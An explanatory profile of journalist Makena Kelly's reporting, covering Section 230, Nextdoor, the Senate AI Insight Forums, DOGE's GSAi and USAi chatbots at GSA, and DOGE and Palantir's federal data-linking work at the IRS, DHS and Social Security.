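# Makena Kelly's reporting on AI policy and DOGE in Washington

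## Who is Makena Kelly, and what did she cover before DOGE?

Makena Kelly is a journalist who covers US politics and technology. She reported on technology policy for The Verge, a technology news site, from 2018 and joined WIRED magazine in November 2023. In 2025 she and her WIRED colleagues reported on the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), the cost-cutting and technology effort that the second Trump administration set up that January, with Elon Musk as its public face. Her stories covered DOGE's plans for AI inside the government and its work to link federal databases.

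### Career

Kelly studied theater in college, according to *Wired's Makena Kelly on Elon Musk, DOGE, and breaking news narratives*, a Nieman Storyboard podcast interview from spring 2025. Her degree is from Nebraska Wesleyan University. She interned at the Lincoln Journal Star in Nebraska, where she covered local crime and politics, and at CQ Roll Call, a Washington publisher that follows Congress, where she covered hearings as they happened.

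Kelly began covering technology at CQ Roll Call because the newsroom had no reporter on the subject. In 2017 the new Trump administration wanted to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike and may not block or slow particular sites. Kelly had followed the previous round of the debate in 2014 as what she calls "an incredibly online teenager". She told Nieman Storyboard that she hadn't planned to be a technology reporter but knew this one debate very well. She still advises young journalists to go where a newsroom needs them.

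Kelly became policy reporter at The Verge and wrote its Hill Report. Bloomberg CityLab's *Makena Kelly*, a short biography from those years, mentions her work on the "fandom" style of American politics, racism on the neighborhood app Nextdoor, and the hearings where Congress questioned Facebook. WIRED hired her as a senior writer for its newly formed politics team. Talking Biz News (2023), which tracks business journalists' job moves, gave her starting date as 27 November.

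### Section 230

In January 2020 Joe Biden, then a Democratic presidential candidate, told the New York Times that Section 230 should be "revoked, immediately". Kelly (2020) covered this for The Verge in *Joe Biden wants to revoke Section 230*, under a line describing the law as a foundational part of the internet.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 gives internet platforms immunity from claims over what other people post on them (Bedell and Major, 2020, *What's Next for Section 230?*). If a user publishes a damaging lie about a neighbor on Facebook, the neighbor can sue the user but generally not Facebook. Without this immunity, a company that hosts millions of posts a day could be sued over any of them, and would have good reason to delete far more or host far less.

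Biden's complaint was about Facebook. Vice's *Online Whiz Kid Joe Biden Thinks We Should Trash a Crucial Law* (2020) called his answer "nearly impenetrable", but he clearly wanted Section 230's protection gone "for Zuckerberg and other platforms". When the interviewer, Charlie Warzel, said the law was foundational to the modern internet, Biden repeated that it should go. Within months, President Trump had signed an executive order against the law. Bedell and Major placed that order in a long line of proposals from both parties.

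The revocation never happened. Gizmodo Australia noted that Biden, once in office, said "reform" instead of "revoke", and by November 2021 his Justice Department was defending the law. *Biden said on the campaign trail he wanted to 'revoke' Section 230* (Ufberg, 2021) examined this reversal. In March 2026 the Senate Commerce Committee held a hearing for the law's thirtieth anniversary, and *Senate Commerce Hearing on 30 Years of Section 230* (Lima-Strong, 2026) described a debate "endlessly stuck in the mud". Kelly's headline accurately reported what Biden wanted as a candidate but turned out to be a poor guide to what he would do as president, as is common in campaign reporting. Her article has lasted better as an explanation, and *Governing Digital Technology*, an open casebook for students, includes it as a three-page reading.

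### Nextdoor

Her Nextdoor story also dealt with who is responsible for what people post, this time on a network that groups users by where they live. Most posts are about lost cats, babysitters and local events, but some are racist. WUSF's *Can Nextdoor Solve Its Racism Problem?* (2021) mentions posts that warned shop owners about children of color walking around their stores.

In June 2020, The Verge published its article on what it called Nextdoor's "Karen problem", after the slang word for an entitled and often racist middle-aged white woman. Black users in several parts of the country complained about posts on the app and said it silenced Black members while giving their white neighbors a platform. InsideHook's *Nextdoor Users Say the Platform Has a Racism Problem* repeated one user's statement from the article, "I don't feel safe at all using it for anything."

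Another user, Kalkidan, knew the names and street addresses of the people in her Nextdoor feed and met them on walks, at the grocery store and at school events, according to KUNC's *Can Nextdoor Solve Its Racism Problem?* (2021), whereas ugly posts on Facebook or Twitter usually come from strangers. She had little legal recourse, because most racist speech is legal in the United States and Section 230 would in any case protect Nextdoor from a suit over a neighbor's words. Any remedy had to come from the company's own moderation.

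Ten months later, when the public radio program *1A* took up the subject, Nextdoor was training its moderators and introducing software that might stop users before they posted something racist. It is hard to say how much The Verge's article had to do with this, because technology companies were under pressure from many directions during the racial justice protests of summer 2020. The article provided specific accounts from named people to support a complaint that a company could otherwise have treated as a matter of a few bad posts.

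### Campaigning online

Kelly took up the beat she has kept longest, how candidates campaign online, during the 2020 election. Lockdowns had stopped ordinary campaigning, so she decided to follow the candidates around the internet instead of riding on their buses. If, after a debate, Bernie Sanders went live on Twitch, a streaming site best known for video games, she watched to learn how the stream worked and what strategy lay behind it. She had grown up with YouTube and streaming, so she already knew the platforms that politicians were starting to use.

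It also brought her sources. Young campaign staff who had ideas about reaching young voters, but had trouble getting their candidates to listen, were glad to talk to a reporter who took their work seriously. She told Nieman Storyboard that this led to "a lot of scoops".

In 2020, The Verge was first to report that Biden's campaign had designed four virtual yard signs for *Animal Crossing: New Horizons*, a Nintendo game in which players decorate their own island. Techdirt's *Animal Crossing Continues To Be An Innovative Playground* (2020) pointed out that protesters for Hong Kong's freedom had already gathered inside the game. The campaign could not knock on doors, so it had reason to go where people were spending their evenings.

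Kelly's interest in "fandom", the idea that some voters now treat a politician much as music fans treat a star, making and spreading material that no campaign ordered, grew out of this work. She kept that interest when she moved to WIRED. In *From Swifties to Socialists*, an episode of the Campaign Trend Podcast, she discussed Zohran Mamdani's campaign for mayor of New York, whose young supporters made fan videos of him and turned his rally speeches into songs. The host, Eric Wilson, runs the Center for Campaign Innovation and makes the podcast for people who work in politics, which suggests that campaign professionals had come to see fandom as relevant to their work.

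### The AI Insight Forums

By 2023 AI had become the main technology question in Congress. Chuck Schumer, the Senate majority leader, thought that ordinary committee hearings were too slow. Fortune (2023) reported that he aimed to pass bipartisan legislation within a year. In Kelly's last months at The Verge, Schumer and three other senators, two of them Republicans, began a series of nine closed meetings, which he called AI Insight Forums. The meetings ran from 13 September to 6 December, and six had taken place by the time Kelly started at WIRED.

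Each forum had a theme, such as elections, the workforce or copyright, and invited guests answered senators' questions and debated one another. The press and the public could not attend. Miller (2023), in *US Senate AI 'Insight Forum' Tracker*, reconstructed the discussions from guest lists, written statements and interviews. Schumer opened the eighth forum, on catastrophic risk, by giving seventeen guests thirty seconds each to state their "p(doom)" and "p(hope)", their estimates of how likely AI as capable as people across the board was to end in disaster or to go well. The first hour covered risks and the second covered remedies.

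In Senate Democrats' *Majority Leader Schumer Delivers Remarks*, Schumer said more than 60 senators attended the opening session. Every guest raised a hand when he asked whether government had a role in regulating AI, but they disagreed on what that role was. Roll Call's *There's consensus, not details, on AI regulation, Schumer says* (2023) mentions a split over a proposal by senators for a new federal agency.

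Before the first meeting, critics objected to the guest list, which included the heads of OpenAI, Meta, Alphabet and X, all companies that any new law would bind. *The U.S. government is getting serious about understanding A.I* (Lazzaro, 2023) quoted a post by Meredith Whittaker, president of the foundation behind the messaging app Signal, who said it was the room to assemble "when your staffers want pictures with tech industry AI celebrities". Civil rights advocates also attended, and later forums had a wider but still uneven mix of guests. At the ninth, on national security, Miller counted two civil society groups and one labor union among 21 guests.

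That imbalance was harder to judge because the forums were closed to the public and press. After the eighth forum, Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, said that the guests who put their p(doom) at zero were almost exactly those with a financial interest in the matter. In an open hearing, anyone could have checked that remark name by name. Senator Schumer's office published participants' statements, but outsiders depended on what guests chose to tell reporters afterward about the discussions.

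Mike Capps, chief executive of the AI company Howso and a guest at the seventh forum, defended the arrangement. Without cameras, he said, nobody was trying to create a partisan moment for television, as senators had in earlier technology hearings. He found the questions well informed and saw about 80 congressional staff members taking notes, as Lazzaro (2023) reported in *2023's most pleasant surprise*. His argument that the arrangement encouraged candor is reasonable, though he was an invited guest himself. In May 2024 the four hosts published a roadmap of recommendations, but Congress did not pass a comprehensive law within the one-year period Schumer had hoped for.

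### DOGE, GSA and TTS

In 2025 Kelly covered a different part of Washington, the agencies that run the government from day to day. On 13 March WIRED published "Inside Elon Musk's 'Digital Coup'", a 5,400-word account of DOGE's arrival in those agencies. Nine journalists shared the byline, and Columbia Journalism Review lists Kelly first. Many of the people she now dealt with were ordinary federal employees who had never spoken to a reporter.

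Despite its name, DOGE was not a department, which only Congress can create. President Trump established it by executive order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office. The order renamed an existing White House technology unit, the US Digital Service, as the US DOGE Service and told federal agencies to set up their own DOGE teams. Stories about DOGE often take place at other organizations, such as the tax agency, because its people worked inside them and needed access to their computer systems.

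They worked at agencies including the General Services Administration (GSA), a permanent agency that dates from 1949. GSA manages federal buildings, negotiates contracts that other agencies use to make purchases, and runs some of the technology they share. Its decisions about which software to buy or build can therefore affect other agencies too.

Technology Transformation Services (TTS), GSA's technology arm, builds and runs shared digital services such as Login.gov, which the public uses to sign in to many government websites. Thomas Shedd, a former Tesla engineer, led TTS from early 2025 until February 2026. TTS and GSA both existed before DOGE, and many of their employees had no part in it.

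## What did she report about DOGE's AI plans at the General Services Administration?

### The staff meeting of 3 February

On Monday 3 February 2025, two weeks after President Trump established DOGE, Thomas Shedd held a meeting with the staff of Technology Transformation Services (TTS). He described an "AI-first strategy" and a GSA that would run like a software startup. He wanted AI coding agents, which are programs that write software with little human help, and a central store of government contracts for analysis. WIRED published an account of the meeting that day.

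WIRED also spoke to a cybersecurity expert, who said the plans raised "red flags". The Daily Beast's *New Leak Reveals Musk Crony’s Plot to Revamp the Federal Government* repeated the expert's reasoning that automating a government isn't like automating a car, and that newcomers who think a process is dumb often find out later how hard it is. Shedd had come to GSA from Tesla.

The New York Times reported details of the same meeting and got no reply from Shedd or GSA. According to Axios' *DOGE's "AI-first" strategy courts disaster* (2025), the Times and other outlets also reported that Musk's allies at DOGE and elsewhere in government wanted to use AI to integrate systems across agencies, assess contracts and recommend cuts.

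A recording of the full meeting became public a day after WIRED's story. 404 Media's *Things Are Going to Get Intense* quotes it at length, and Shedd's words support WIRED on both main points. He spoke of "making AI coding agents available for all agencies" and of "a centralized place to put contracts so we can run analysis". According to AP's *Two of Elon Musk’s top DOGE hires are a married couple*, he also told staff that having all the contracts in one database would make it easier to work out which to eliminate.

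The recording also included a dispute over Login.gov, which was not connected to Social Security or any other agency's records on individuals. Shedd wanted those agencies to open secure channels so Login.gov could check who people were and detect fraud. In a written question, an employee called this "an illegal task" because the Privacy Act forbids agencies to share personal information without consent. Shedd replied that users would give consent. "If we hit a roadblock, then we hit a roadblock," he said, adding that the team should still push forward.

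The employee called the plan illegal, but no court had considered it. The objection was to sharing data without consent, so Shedd's answer would resolve it if users really could refuse. But he had no design to show, only what he called a vision that still needed work. The Daily Beast misread the exchange when it described the data as federal employees' own, because Login.gov serves the public. The proposal therefore fit into DOGE's wider effort to link the government's records on ordinary people.

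One employee told 404 Media that the reaction inside TTS was "pretty unanimously negative". The employee worried mainly about security, because government programmers already have to guard against foreign attempts to plant backdoors in their code, and AI-written code could add unintended vulnerabilities. The employee also objected to training such software on federal contracts when Musk's companies held billions of dollars in those contracts. This is one anonymous person's account of a large group's mood, but questions on the recording suggest that others in the meeting were also uneasy.

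Shedd also mentioned a written "AI Strategy Document". Jason Koebler of 404 Media asked GSA for it under the Freedom of Information Act, but *AI Document*, the public page for his request, lists the request as rejected. Without the document, the recording is the best evidence of what Shedd planned.

### GSAi

Later in February, WIRED reported that GSA was working on a chatbot, and in early March it reported that DOGE had deployed one, called GSAi. Nolan (2025) summarized the March story for Fortune in *Elon Musk’s DOGE is reportedly automating government tasks with an AI chatbot*, writing that about 150 GSA workers had tried the chatbot in a February pilot and about 1,500 now had access. Nolan credits WIRED but does not name its reporters, so Kelly's part in the story is unclear.

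GSAi looked and worked much like ChatGPT. Users could choose among Anthropic's Claude Haiku 3.5 (the default), Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.5 v2 and Meta's Llama 3.2, according to Engadget's *DOGE has reportedly started rolling out a custom chatbot*. GSA built a controlled way for employees to use these commercial models and did not train its own.

In an internal memo, GSA suggested that employees use the chatbot to draft emails, create talking points, summarize text and write code. It also told them not to enter personal details, "controlled unclassified information" or any nonpublic federal information, including their own work products and internal emails. These rules excluded much of their ordinary work. For example, a contracting officer could ask for help wording a refusal to a supplier but could not paste in the supplier's confidential bid.

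One employee told WIRED that GSAi was "about as good as an intern" and gave "generic and guessable answers". This is a single opinion, but the restrictions make it easy to believe, since a chatbot that has no information about the case can give only general advice.

The project predated DOGE. It began during President Biden's term with a small GSA technology team called 10x, according to Gülen (2025), in *Is AI about to replace thousands of government workers?*, and BGR's *DOGE Might Replace Some Government Workers With AI* describes it at that stage as a test program with guardrails. WIRED's sources also said the chatbot had been in development for months and DOGE had greatly sped up its release. They added that DOGE hoped to eventually use it on contract and procurement data, which was also one of Shedd's aims in the February meeting.

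GSA itself announced the chatbot on 20 March, according to MeriTalk, and opened it to all its staff. In FedScoop's *GSA debuts new generative AI tool for workers*, an agency official said that employees should not use it to make official decisions and that the models had no access to GSA's internal knowledge bases. GSA logged what employees typed but did not treat the conversations as federal records.

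### The job cuts

GSA was shrinking quickly as the chatbot arrived. In February two GSA officials told NPR (2025) that leaders of the agency, which then had about 12,000 employees, planned to halve its spending on programs, contracts and salaries. Fowler, McLaughlin and colleagues (2025) reported for NPR in *DOGE's effort to slash government is now coming for buildings* that by 8 March GSA had abruptly fired more than 1,000 employees and aimed to cut the Public Buildings Service, which manages federal property, by 63%.

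GSA also cut staff who build software. It closed 18F, a unit of 90 to 100 technologists, designers and product managers inside TTS that helped other agencies with their digital services. Managers then told the rest of TTS to expect a 50% cut, Nextgov/FCW reported. In February, Shedd had praised TTS as one of the government's most respected technology groups. The employee who spoke to 404 Media had predicted that the administration would take the people it wanted from TTS and let most of the organization wither.

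The Public Buildings Service shrank from more than 5,600 employees to about 3,100 during 2025. Most of the reduction came through voluntary departures, according to GovExec's *Severe staffing cuts at GSA are harming agencies across government, watchdog says* (2026). The watchdog found that GSA had made the cuts without analyzing which skills it needed. Other agencies no longer knew whom to contact at GSA, and some had to delay projects.

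GSA rescinded 392 firings in September 2025, and in spring 2026 it was hiring for the buildings division again, mainly in facilities management, acquisition and project management, according to GlobeSt's *After mass firings GSA looks to rehire staff* (2026).

### Was GSAi meant to replace staff?

Several outlets linked the chatbot to the cuts. Gizmodo ran the headline *DOGE is replacing fired workers with a chatbot*. Nolan wrote more cautiously that the chatbot could be a way to justify the firings by making the remaining workers more productive, but cited nobody at GSA or DOGE who had said so.

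The best support for the idea comes from Shedd, who said in the February meeting that many programs would still need to exist as the government got smaller, "which is this huge opportunity for technology and automation to come in full force". He was talking about automation in general and did not mention GSAi in the passages that 404 Media published. But he was clearly reasoning that fewer people would have to run much the same programs and that software would make up some of the difference.

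Musk reportedly went further at the Milken conference in May 2025, saying that AI should replace some public-sector functions (Buntz, 2025, *Musk tests AI-powered government layoffs under Trump’s DOGE agenda*). In mid-February, however, Axios had found that nobody at DOGE had publicly discussed using AI to replace the employees it had recently let go.

The rest of the evidence for a plan to replace people with AI is mostly timing. GSAi spread through the agency in the same weeks as the firings, but 10x had begun it before DOGE existed. DOGE's decision to speed up the release is consistent with such a plan, but equally consistent with a wish to show quick results or with Shedd's general enthusiasm for AI.

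GSA gave a different purpose in its March announcement, saying that staff had asked for such a tool and that commercial chatbots might not meet the government's security and privacy requirements. Stephen Ehikian, the acting administrator, compared the chatbot to "giving a personal computer to every worker". The official who spoke to FedScoop said that GSA would judge it by how many people adopted it, "not hours or workers saved". An agency in the middle of mass firings had a strong motive to say this, so the statements alone can't establish the chatbot's purpose.

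Employees' use of the chatbot is better evidence. GSA's evaluation staff examined the logs for the five weeks after the launch, from 21 March to 25 April 2025, and GSA published the results. Of roughly 11,450 employees, 3,959 tried the chatbot, or about 35%. The median user entered six prompts in that period. About 2% of the workforce, perhaps 230 people, used it daily, and another 9% used it weekly.

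The evaluators also surveyed employees, and 281 answered. Frequent users were more likely to respond, so the results probably make the chatbot look better than it is. Even so, a third named inaccurate content as a barrier to using it more, and a third named poor output. The most common complaint, from 52%, was that the chatbot did not connect to the systems they worked in. Users said it mainly saved time, usually on drafting, editing, summarizing and research.

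Most employees had never opened the chatbot, so it could not have done the work of the thousands who left that year. Many of those who left managed buildings, which a chatbot can't do, and GSA later had to recruit people for that work. GSA's leaders are also unlikely to have had a detailed plan for replacing staff with software, because they had not analyzed which skills the agency needed.

In July Ehikian gave a much higher figure, telling a conference, "Fifty percent, on average, of GSA employees are using this tool every single day." FedScoop, which reported the remark in *GSA acting head says nearly half of agency workforce is using GSAi*, could not establish how GSA had calculated the figure. Use may well have grown after April, but a rise from 2% to 50% in about three months would be extraordinary, and the two figures probably measure different things.

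At the same event, Ehikian said that automation had saved GSA more than 300,000 hours in half a year and that the effort was "not about eliminating workers". Those hours came from a separate automation program, best known for software that repeats fixed office tasks, so they aren't evidence of what GSAi did. He also described DOGE's cuts as a first phase of "slimming down" and said that a second phase would bring new technologies into a smaller GSA and restructure its workforce. Shedd had said something similar in February. GSA's leaders cut first and hoped that automation would help afterward, which is a weaker claim than that they built GSAi to take particular people's jobs.

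### From GSAi to USAi

Shedd wanted TTS's AI tools to spread beyond GSA. By June 2025 his team was building a site called AI.gov, with tools that the rest of the government would have to use, according to 404 Media's *GitHub is leaking Trump’s plans to accelerate AI across government*. But when GSA launched USAi in August, agencies could choose whether to join.

USAi grew out of GSAi. FedScoop's *GSA to unveil USAi, a new tool for federal agencies* reported at the launch that USAi "builds upon" the internal chatbot, and GSA's *Accelerating government AI adoption with USAi* describes how a team turned an early chatbot prototype into USAi Chat. According to MeriTalk, Zach Whitman, GSA's chief AI officer, said in spring 2025 that GSAi had a chatbot, a programming interface that let other software call the models, and a console for comparing them. USAi has the same three parts.

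GSA had also called its internal chatbot GSA Chat, and still used that older name in a spring 2026 statement. But by September 2025, its official AI strategy, *AI strategies and compliance plan* (Whitman, 2025), already described the "USAi general chatbot" as the service for every GSA employee.

USAi began as a free six-month trial that let agencies test models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta side by side before deciding what to buy. Grok, the chatbot from Musk's company xAI, was not included at launch, although GSA programmers had discussed adding it to GSAi a month earlier. GSA tested each model for harmful output, answer quality and resistance to deliberate attempts to break it. On the afternoon before the launch, the government's chief AI officers had not yet been briefed, a person familiar with the matter told FedScoop.

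GSA presented USAi as a way to carry out the AI Action Plan, the national AI strategy that the White House published in July 2025. Under the plan, GSA was to create an "AI procurement toolbox" so that agencies would buy AI in a uniform way, and agencies were to give access to advanced language models to every employee whose work could benefit. USAi served both aims. GSA had wanted to share its chatbot with other agencies since March, four months before the plan came out, so the plan gave an existing project a presidential mandate and a larger audience.

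In the strategy, Whitman sorts GSA's uses of AI into three tiers. The first is the chatbot, used for drafting, summaries and simple code. In the second, GSA's own programs call the models directly for tasks such as drafting procurement documents or checking data for errors, and some chain several steps together to help contracting officers. The third covers AI inside other products, including face matching to verify people's identity on Login.gov. Contracts, coding and Login.gov had all come up in Shedd's meeting, but the strategy pairs them with impact statements, independent testing and human review. Whitman says the first aim of GSA's early pilots was "drudge reduction".

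The strategy also includes plans to hire data scientists, machine-learning engineers and designers. GSA had closed 18F, which employed people in similar roles, about seven months earlier.

### After Shedd

Shedd left TTS in February 2026 to become GSA's senior adviser for fraud prevention. GSA's *Greg Barbaccia Appointed Acting Director of the Technology Transformation Services* credited him with expanding Login.gov, cleaning up Sam.gov and "drastically reducing operating costs". It did not list GSAi, USAi or coding agents among his achievements. His successor, Barbaccia, was already the federal chief information officer, the White House official who oversees technology across the government.

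Later that month Trump ordered all agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and on 27 February GSA removed its models from USAi. A federal court in California paused the order on 26 March, and GSA restored the models (GSA, 2026). Claude had been GSAi's default model a year earlier, but GSA had said from the start that it did not want to depend on one vendor. A service that relied only on Anthropic would have stopped working when GSA removed the models.

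By then many federal workers were getting AI directly from the companies, at steep discounts GSA had negotiated under OneGov, a program through which it buys for the whole government. In August 2026 FedScoop reported that millions of federal employees had been using ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude under these deals, which were about to expire. OpenAI replaced its flat fee with a charge based on use (Robles, 2026, *GSA unveils new, token-based OneGov discount with OpenAI*). In October Anthropic agreed to a 40% discount on the same kind of pricing, with no minimum purchase (FedScoop, 2026, *GSA expands OneGov agreement with Anthropic, touting steep discounts*).

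USAi also stopped being free. GSA announced the change on its website at the start of September 2026, according to *USAi is no longer free for federal agencies, website update says* (Will, 2026). In FedScoop's *What do agencies get now that USAi isn’t free?* (2026), an agency official said GSA would pass on its OneGov savings and handle buying and testing the models, work described in the headline as "boring". Agencies that can buy the same models directly must now decide whether to pay for that help.

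In 2026, after Shedd had left TTS, the federal chief information officer made a similar argument about a smaller workforce, telling Nextgov/FCW that the administration hoped AI could mitigate its staffing losses.

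## What did she report about DOGE's access to federal data?

In spring 2025, Kelly followed DOGE from GSA to the Internal Revenue Service (IRS). In *Palantir*, a Democracy Now! interview that June, she recalled that GSA officials, including Thomas Shedd, had said their main goal was to centralize data across the government. President Trump was pushing in the same direction, and on 20 March had ordered agency heads to remove "unnecessary barriers" to sharing data.

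### The hackathon and the mega API

In early April, WIRED reported that DOGE was planning a "hackathon", a short burst of group programming, in Washington, where dozens of IRS engineers would build a "mega API". An application programming interface, or API, is the part of a system that accepts requests from other programs, such as a request for one taxpayer's latest return. According to SiliconANGLE's *Elon Musk’s DOGE aims to hack the IRS* (2025), the IRS keeps its data in many separate systems, and DOGE wanted to move it onto one cloud platform. Privileged users could then view all IRS data from a single access point.

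WIRED's first story mentioned Palantir only as a possible partner. Palantir is a data-analysis company and longtime defense contractor that Peter Thiel co-founded. TechRadar's *DOGE planning "hackathon" to build a "mega API"* noted that DOGE representatives kept bringing up the company. A few days later, a handful of Palantir representatives were reportedly working on the project with the IRS engineers, according to heise online's *Hackathon*. By 18 April, WIRED's sources expected the project to run on Foundry, Palantir's software for combining data from several sources and searching it in one place.

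A former senior IRS official also told CNN that Palantir was at the event. In *DOGE is building a master database for immigration enforcement, sources say*, Alvarez, Serfaty and colleagues reported that the Treasury Department, which oversees the IRS, described the event as "a seminar of various strategy sessions" for the agency's most talented engineers. Neither side disputed that the event took place, but they disagreed about its name and purpose.

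There was an ordinary justification for such a project. The IRS's criminal investigators had no central system for their cases and kept evidence in folders on individual agents' computers and in locking filing cabinets, according to IRS documents that 404 Media obtained in 2026. But heise online pointed out that with a single access point, an intruder would have to break into only one system.

Later records support this part of Kelly's reporting better than any other. In September 2025 Treasury announced that it had hired Palantir to create "a common API layer", a statement reproduced in the House Ways and Means Committee's *Smith* (2025). The one-year contract began on 24 September and was worth up to $14.2 million, according to HigherGov (2025), a database of federal contracts. Its stated purpose was to make IRS data "easily accessible to any app". The documents in 404 Media's *Here is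 the Contract for Palantir’s Super API for the IRS* specify Foundry, as WIRED's sources had expected. But a purchase description is not enough to determine how many IRS systems the finished interface reaches or who may use it.

### The immigration database

On 18 April Kelly and her colleague Vittoria Elliott published "DOGE Is Building a Master Database to Surveil and Track Immigrants". Kelly told Democracy Now! that she had been hearing for some time about links between databases at the IRS, the Social Security Administration and the Department of Homeland Security, but that their purpose was at first "very unclear". She and Elliott concluded that DOGE was combining these records to help find immigrants. 404 Media reported that the data also included voting records and biometrics.

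CNN confirmed the outline with its own sources a week later and credited WIRED with the first report. Its sources said officials wanted to build "targeting lists" quickly for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which arrests and deports people, because some existing lists were full of errors. The day before WIRED's story, Gerry Connolly, the senior Democrat on the House Oversight Committee, wrote that whistleblowers had described a single database drawn from Social Security, tax and health records. The whistleblowers also described DOGE staff carrying backpacks full of laptops, each with access to a different agency. All these accounts rely on unnamed people, some of whom may have contributed to more than one account.

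Trump gave a different purpose, telling Time magazine that DOGE was assembling personal data to find waste and fraud. When the interviewer asked whether it would help round up migrants for deportation, he said, "not that I know of, no."

In April, ICE separately agreed to pay Palantir $30 million for ImmigrationOS, a system to identify people for removal, track those who leave voluntarily and organize deportations, according to the Immigration Policy Tracking Project. The contract proves that Palantir was building immigration tools, but not that DOGE was merging other agencies' records into them, which was the new claim in Kelly and Elliott's story.

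### One database or many?

Suppose a man applied for immigration status in 2021 and gave an address in Houston. In 2023 he moved to Denver, and he has filed his taxes from there since. The immigration service still has his Houston address, while the IRS has his Denver one. An officer who can search only immigration records will look for him in Houston.

With a central database, the government copies both sets of records into one store and matches them to the same man, so an officer who searches it finds both addresses. With linked systems, the records stay where they are. The officer's search goes to both the immigration system and the IRS system, and the software shows the two addresses side by side.

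The officer sees the same screen either way, but the risks differ. A central copy goes out of date unless someone keeps updating it, and an intruder can take all of it. Linked systems stay current, and the IRS can log or refuse each request if its engineers have built in that ability. Both designs can mix up two people with similar details.

To explain why the project mattered, Kelly told Democracy Now! that immigrants often move after they apply and that the IRS often has their most recent address. She said the effort had shifted from "building one giant database" to "unifying data at every single agency". If the IRS and DHS each had a Foundry system, she said, the two could "talk to each other incredibly easily", and nobody would have to put all the data in one place. That depended on the systems being compatible, "which it looks like they could be".

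By Kelly's own June account, then, "master database" was the wrong term for the government-wide project. It better fits DOGE's plan for the IRS, which was to put that one agency's data on one platform. Kelly used the terms inconsistently, and earlier in the same interview she spoke of mixing several agencies' data "into one database". CNN's sources also described one huge repository in April, so the phrase wasn't just a headline writer's exaggeration, and people inside the government may have been planning a single database before the approach changed.

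DHS's later changes to SAVE, its system for checking immigration status, look more like what she described in June. By mid-August 2025, DHS had linked SAVE to Social Security records, so officials could check someone's citizenship with a name, a date of birth and the last four digits of a Social Security number. SAVE has wrongly flagged some US citizens, according to Michigan Public's *The Trump administration admits even more ways DOGE accessed sensitive personal data* (2026).

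In January 2026 404 Media's *‘ELITE’* described a real version of the address search, a Palantir tool that shows ICE officers possible deportation targets on a map, with a file on each person and a "confidence score" for their current address. Fortune (2026) reported that some of the addresses come from the Department of Health and Human Services, including Medicaid data. The tool supports Kelly's point that ICE could locate people through records they had given to other agencies, but not her expectation about tax data.

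On 7 April 2025 the IRS agreed to give ICE information from tax records, including addresses, on people suspected of defying deportation orders. An agreement like this doesn't need a central database or a live link, because one agency can send the other a list. In February 2026 a second federal judge ordered the IRS to stop sharing home addresses with ICE, 404 Media reported.

### What Kelly did not know

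When Juan González of Democracy Now! asked what checks there were on merging the data, Kelly replied, "we don't really know for sure what the checks are." She didn't know whether staff outside DHS would be able to run searches, whether anyone had a master plan, or what oversight would look like. She called the project "a big idea" that was proceeding agency by agency, and said some contracts were still unsigned.

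She was right about the contracts. ICE's ImmigrationOS deal was in place by June. So was a $1.5 million IRS extension that paid Palantir from 18 April to finish mapping the agency's data, according to OrangeSlices AI's *IRS extends Palantir contract to finalize Data Ontology Mapping of IRS Infrastructure*. But the contract for the unified API came three months later.

Strict rules existed on paper, and ten Democrats in Congress set them out in a 17 June letter to Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, which the Senate Finance Committee (2025) hosts on its website. A federal employee who looks at a tax return without an authorized purpose commits a crime, even if they never disclose what was in it. The Privacy Act requires agencies to publish how they routinely use personal records and to sign a detailed agreement before matching them by computer with another agency's records.

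The lawmakers, led by Senator Ron Wyden and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, called a searchable "mega-database" of tax returns a "surveillance nightmare". They asked Palantir to list its federal contracts and to say what it had refused to do for the administration. They relied on The New York Times for their account of the IRS project and mainly on 404 Media for their account of ICE's work. Their letter explains why the mega API could be illegal, depending on its use, but it isn't independent evidence for Kelly's reporting.

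### Palantir's defense

In a written reply the same day, Palantir said it "is not building a master database" and neither conducted nor enabled mass surveillance of Americans, according to Nextgov's *Democrats press Palantir about reported creation of IRS ‘mega-database’* (2025).

Palantir (2026) gave a fuller defense in a March 2026 letter to the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. It said that each customer's copy of its software was "legally, technically, and operationally distinct" and kept a permanent log of what users did. It also said that ELITE found likely addresses for specific people, such as those with final deportation orders, and was not meant for picking out places where many of them might live. 404 Media had reported, from internal ICE material and an official's sworn testimony, that ICE was using it to pick out such places. Both accounts can be true,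 since ICE can use a tool in ways its maker didn't intend.

This defense contradicts the April idea of one central database much more than it contradicts what Kelly said in June, when she described separate systems. Palantir acknowledged that ELITE combines DHS data with "limited data shared by other departments" under an agreement. It claimed only that any exchange it helped with followed the law, not that separate systems could never exchange data. EFF called the denial of a master database a "red herring" largely for this reason. How easily two agencies' Foundry systems can exchange data in practice remains untested.

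Kelly's view of the companies was harsher by July, when she appeared on the program again the day after protests outside Palantir's offices. In Democracy Now!'s *Purge Palantir*, she said that Palantir, the weapons maker Anduril and other technology firms were "trying to find opportunity in this chaos". That is her interpretation of their motives, but Palantir did win new work at ICE and the IRS that year, and former Palantir employees held senior government posts, including Gregory Barbaccia, the federal chief information officer. Michael McGrath, who used to run a competitor, said connections to Thiel and Musk made deals "come faster", according to MPR News' *How Palantir, the secretive tech company, is rising in the Trump era*.

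But Palantir was growing in Washington well before DOGE. It had worked with ICE since the Obama administration, and it won a Navy contract worth nearly $1 billion in November 2024. Its new contracts show that it benefited from the administration's priorities, but not that it needed the disorder at the agencies to win them. In June Kelly had gone further and said the company was becoming an "operation system for the entire government", which is also a judgment. By then DHS and several health agencies were using Foundry, but they are far from the whole government.

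### The Social Security disclosures

The most serious later evidence comes from the Social Security Administration, where Kelly had heard only "some discussion" of unifying data. Unions and a retirees' group had sued in February 2025 to block DOGE's access to the agency's records. On 20 March Judge Ellen Hollander temporarily barred DOGE staff from the personal data, and on 6 June the Supreme Court allowed them access again while the case continued.

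That August Charles Borges, the agency's chief data officer, filed a whistleblower complaint about what he said happened next. *Protected Whistleblower Disclosure of Charles Borges* (2025), a letter from his lawyers at the Government Accountability Project, concerns a file called Numident, which holds what people submitted when they applied for a Social Security number, including their birthplace, citizenship and parents' names. On 10 June John Solly, whom the lawyers linked to DOGE, asked for a cloud environment that could hold the data. Career staff rated the plan a very high risk and warned that unauthorized access would be "catastrophic". Another DOGE-linked official approved copying the data on 25 June. Three weeks later Aram Moghaddassi, the chief information officer, authorized the system and wrote that "the business need is higher than the security risk".

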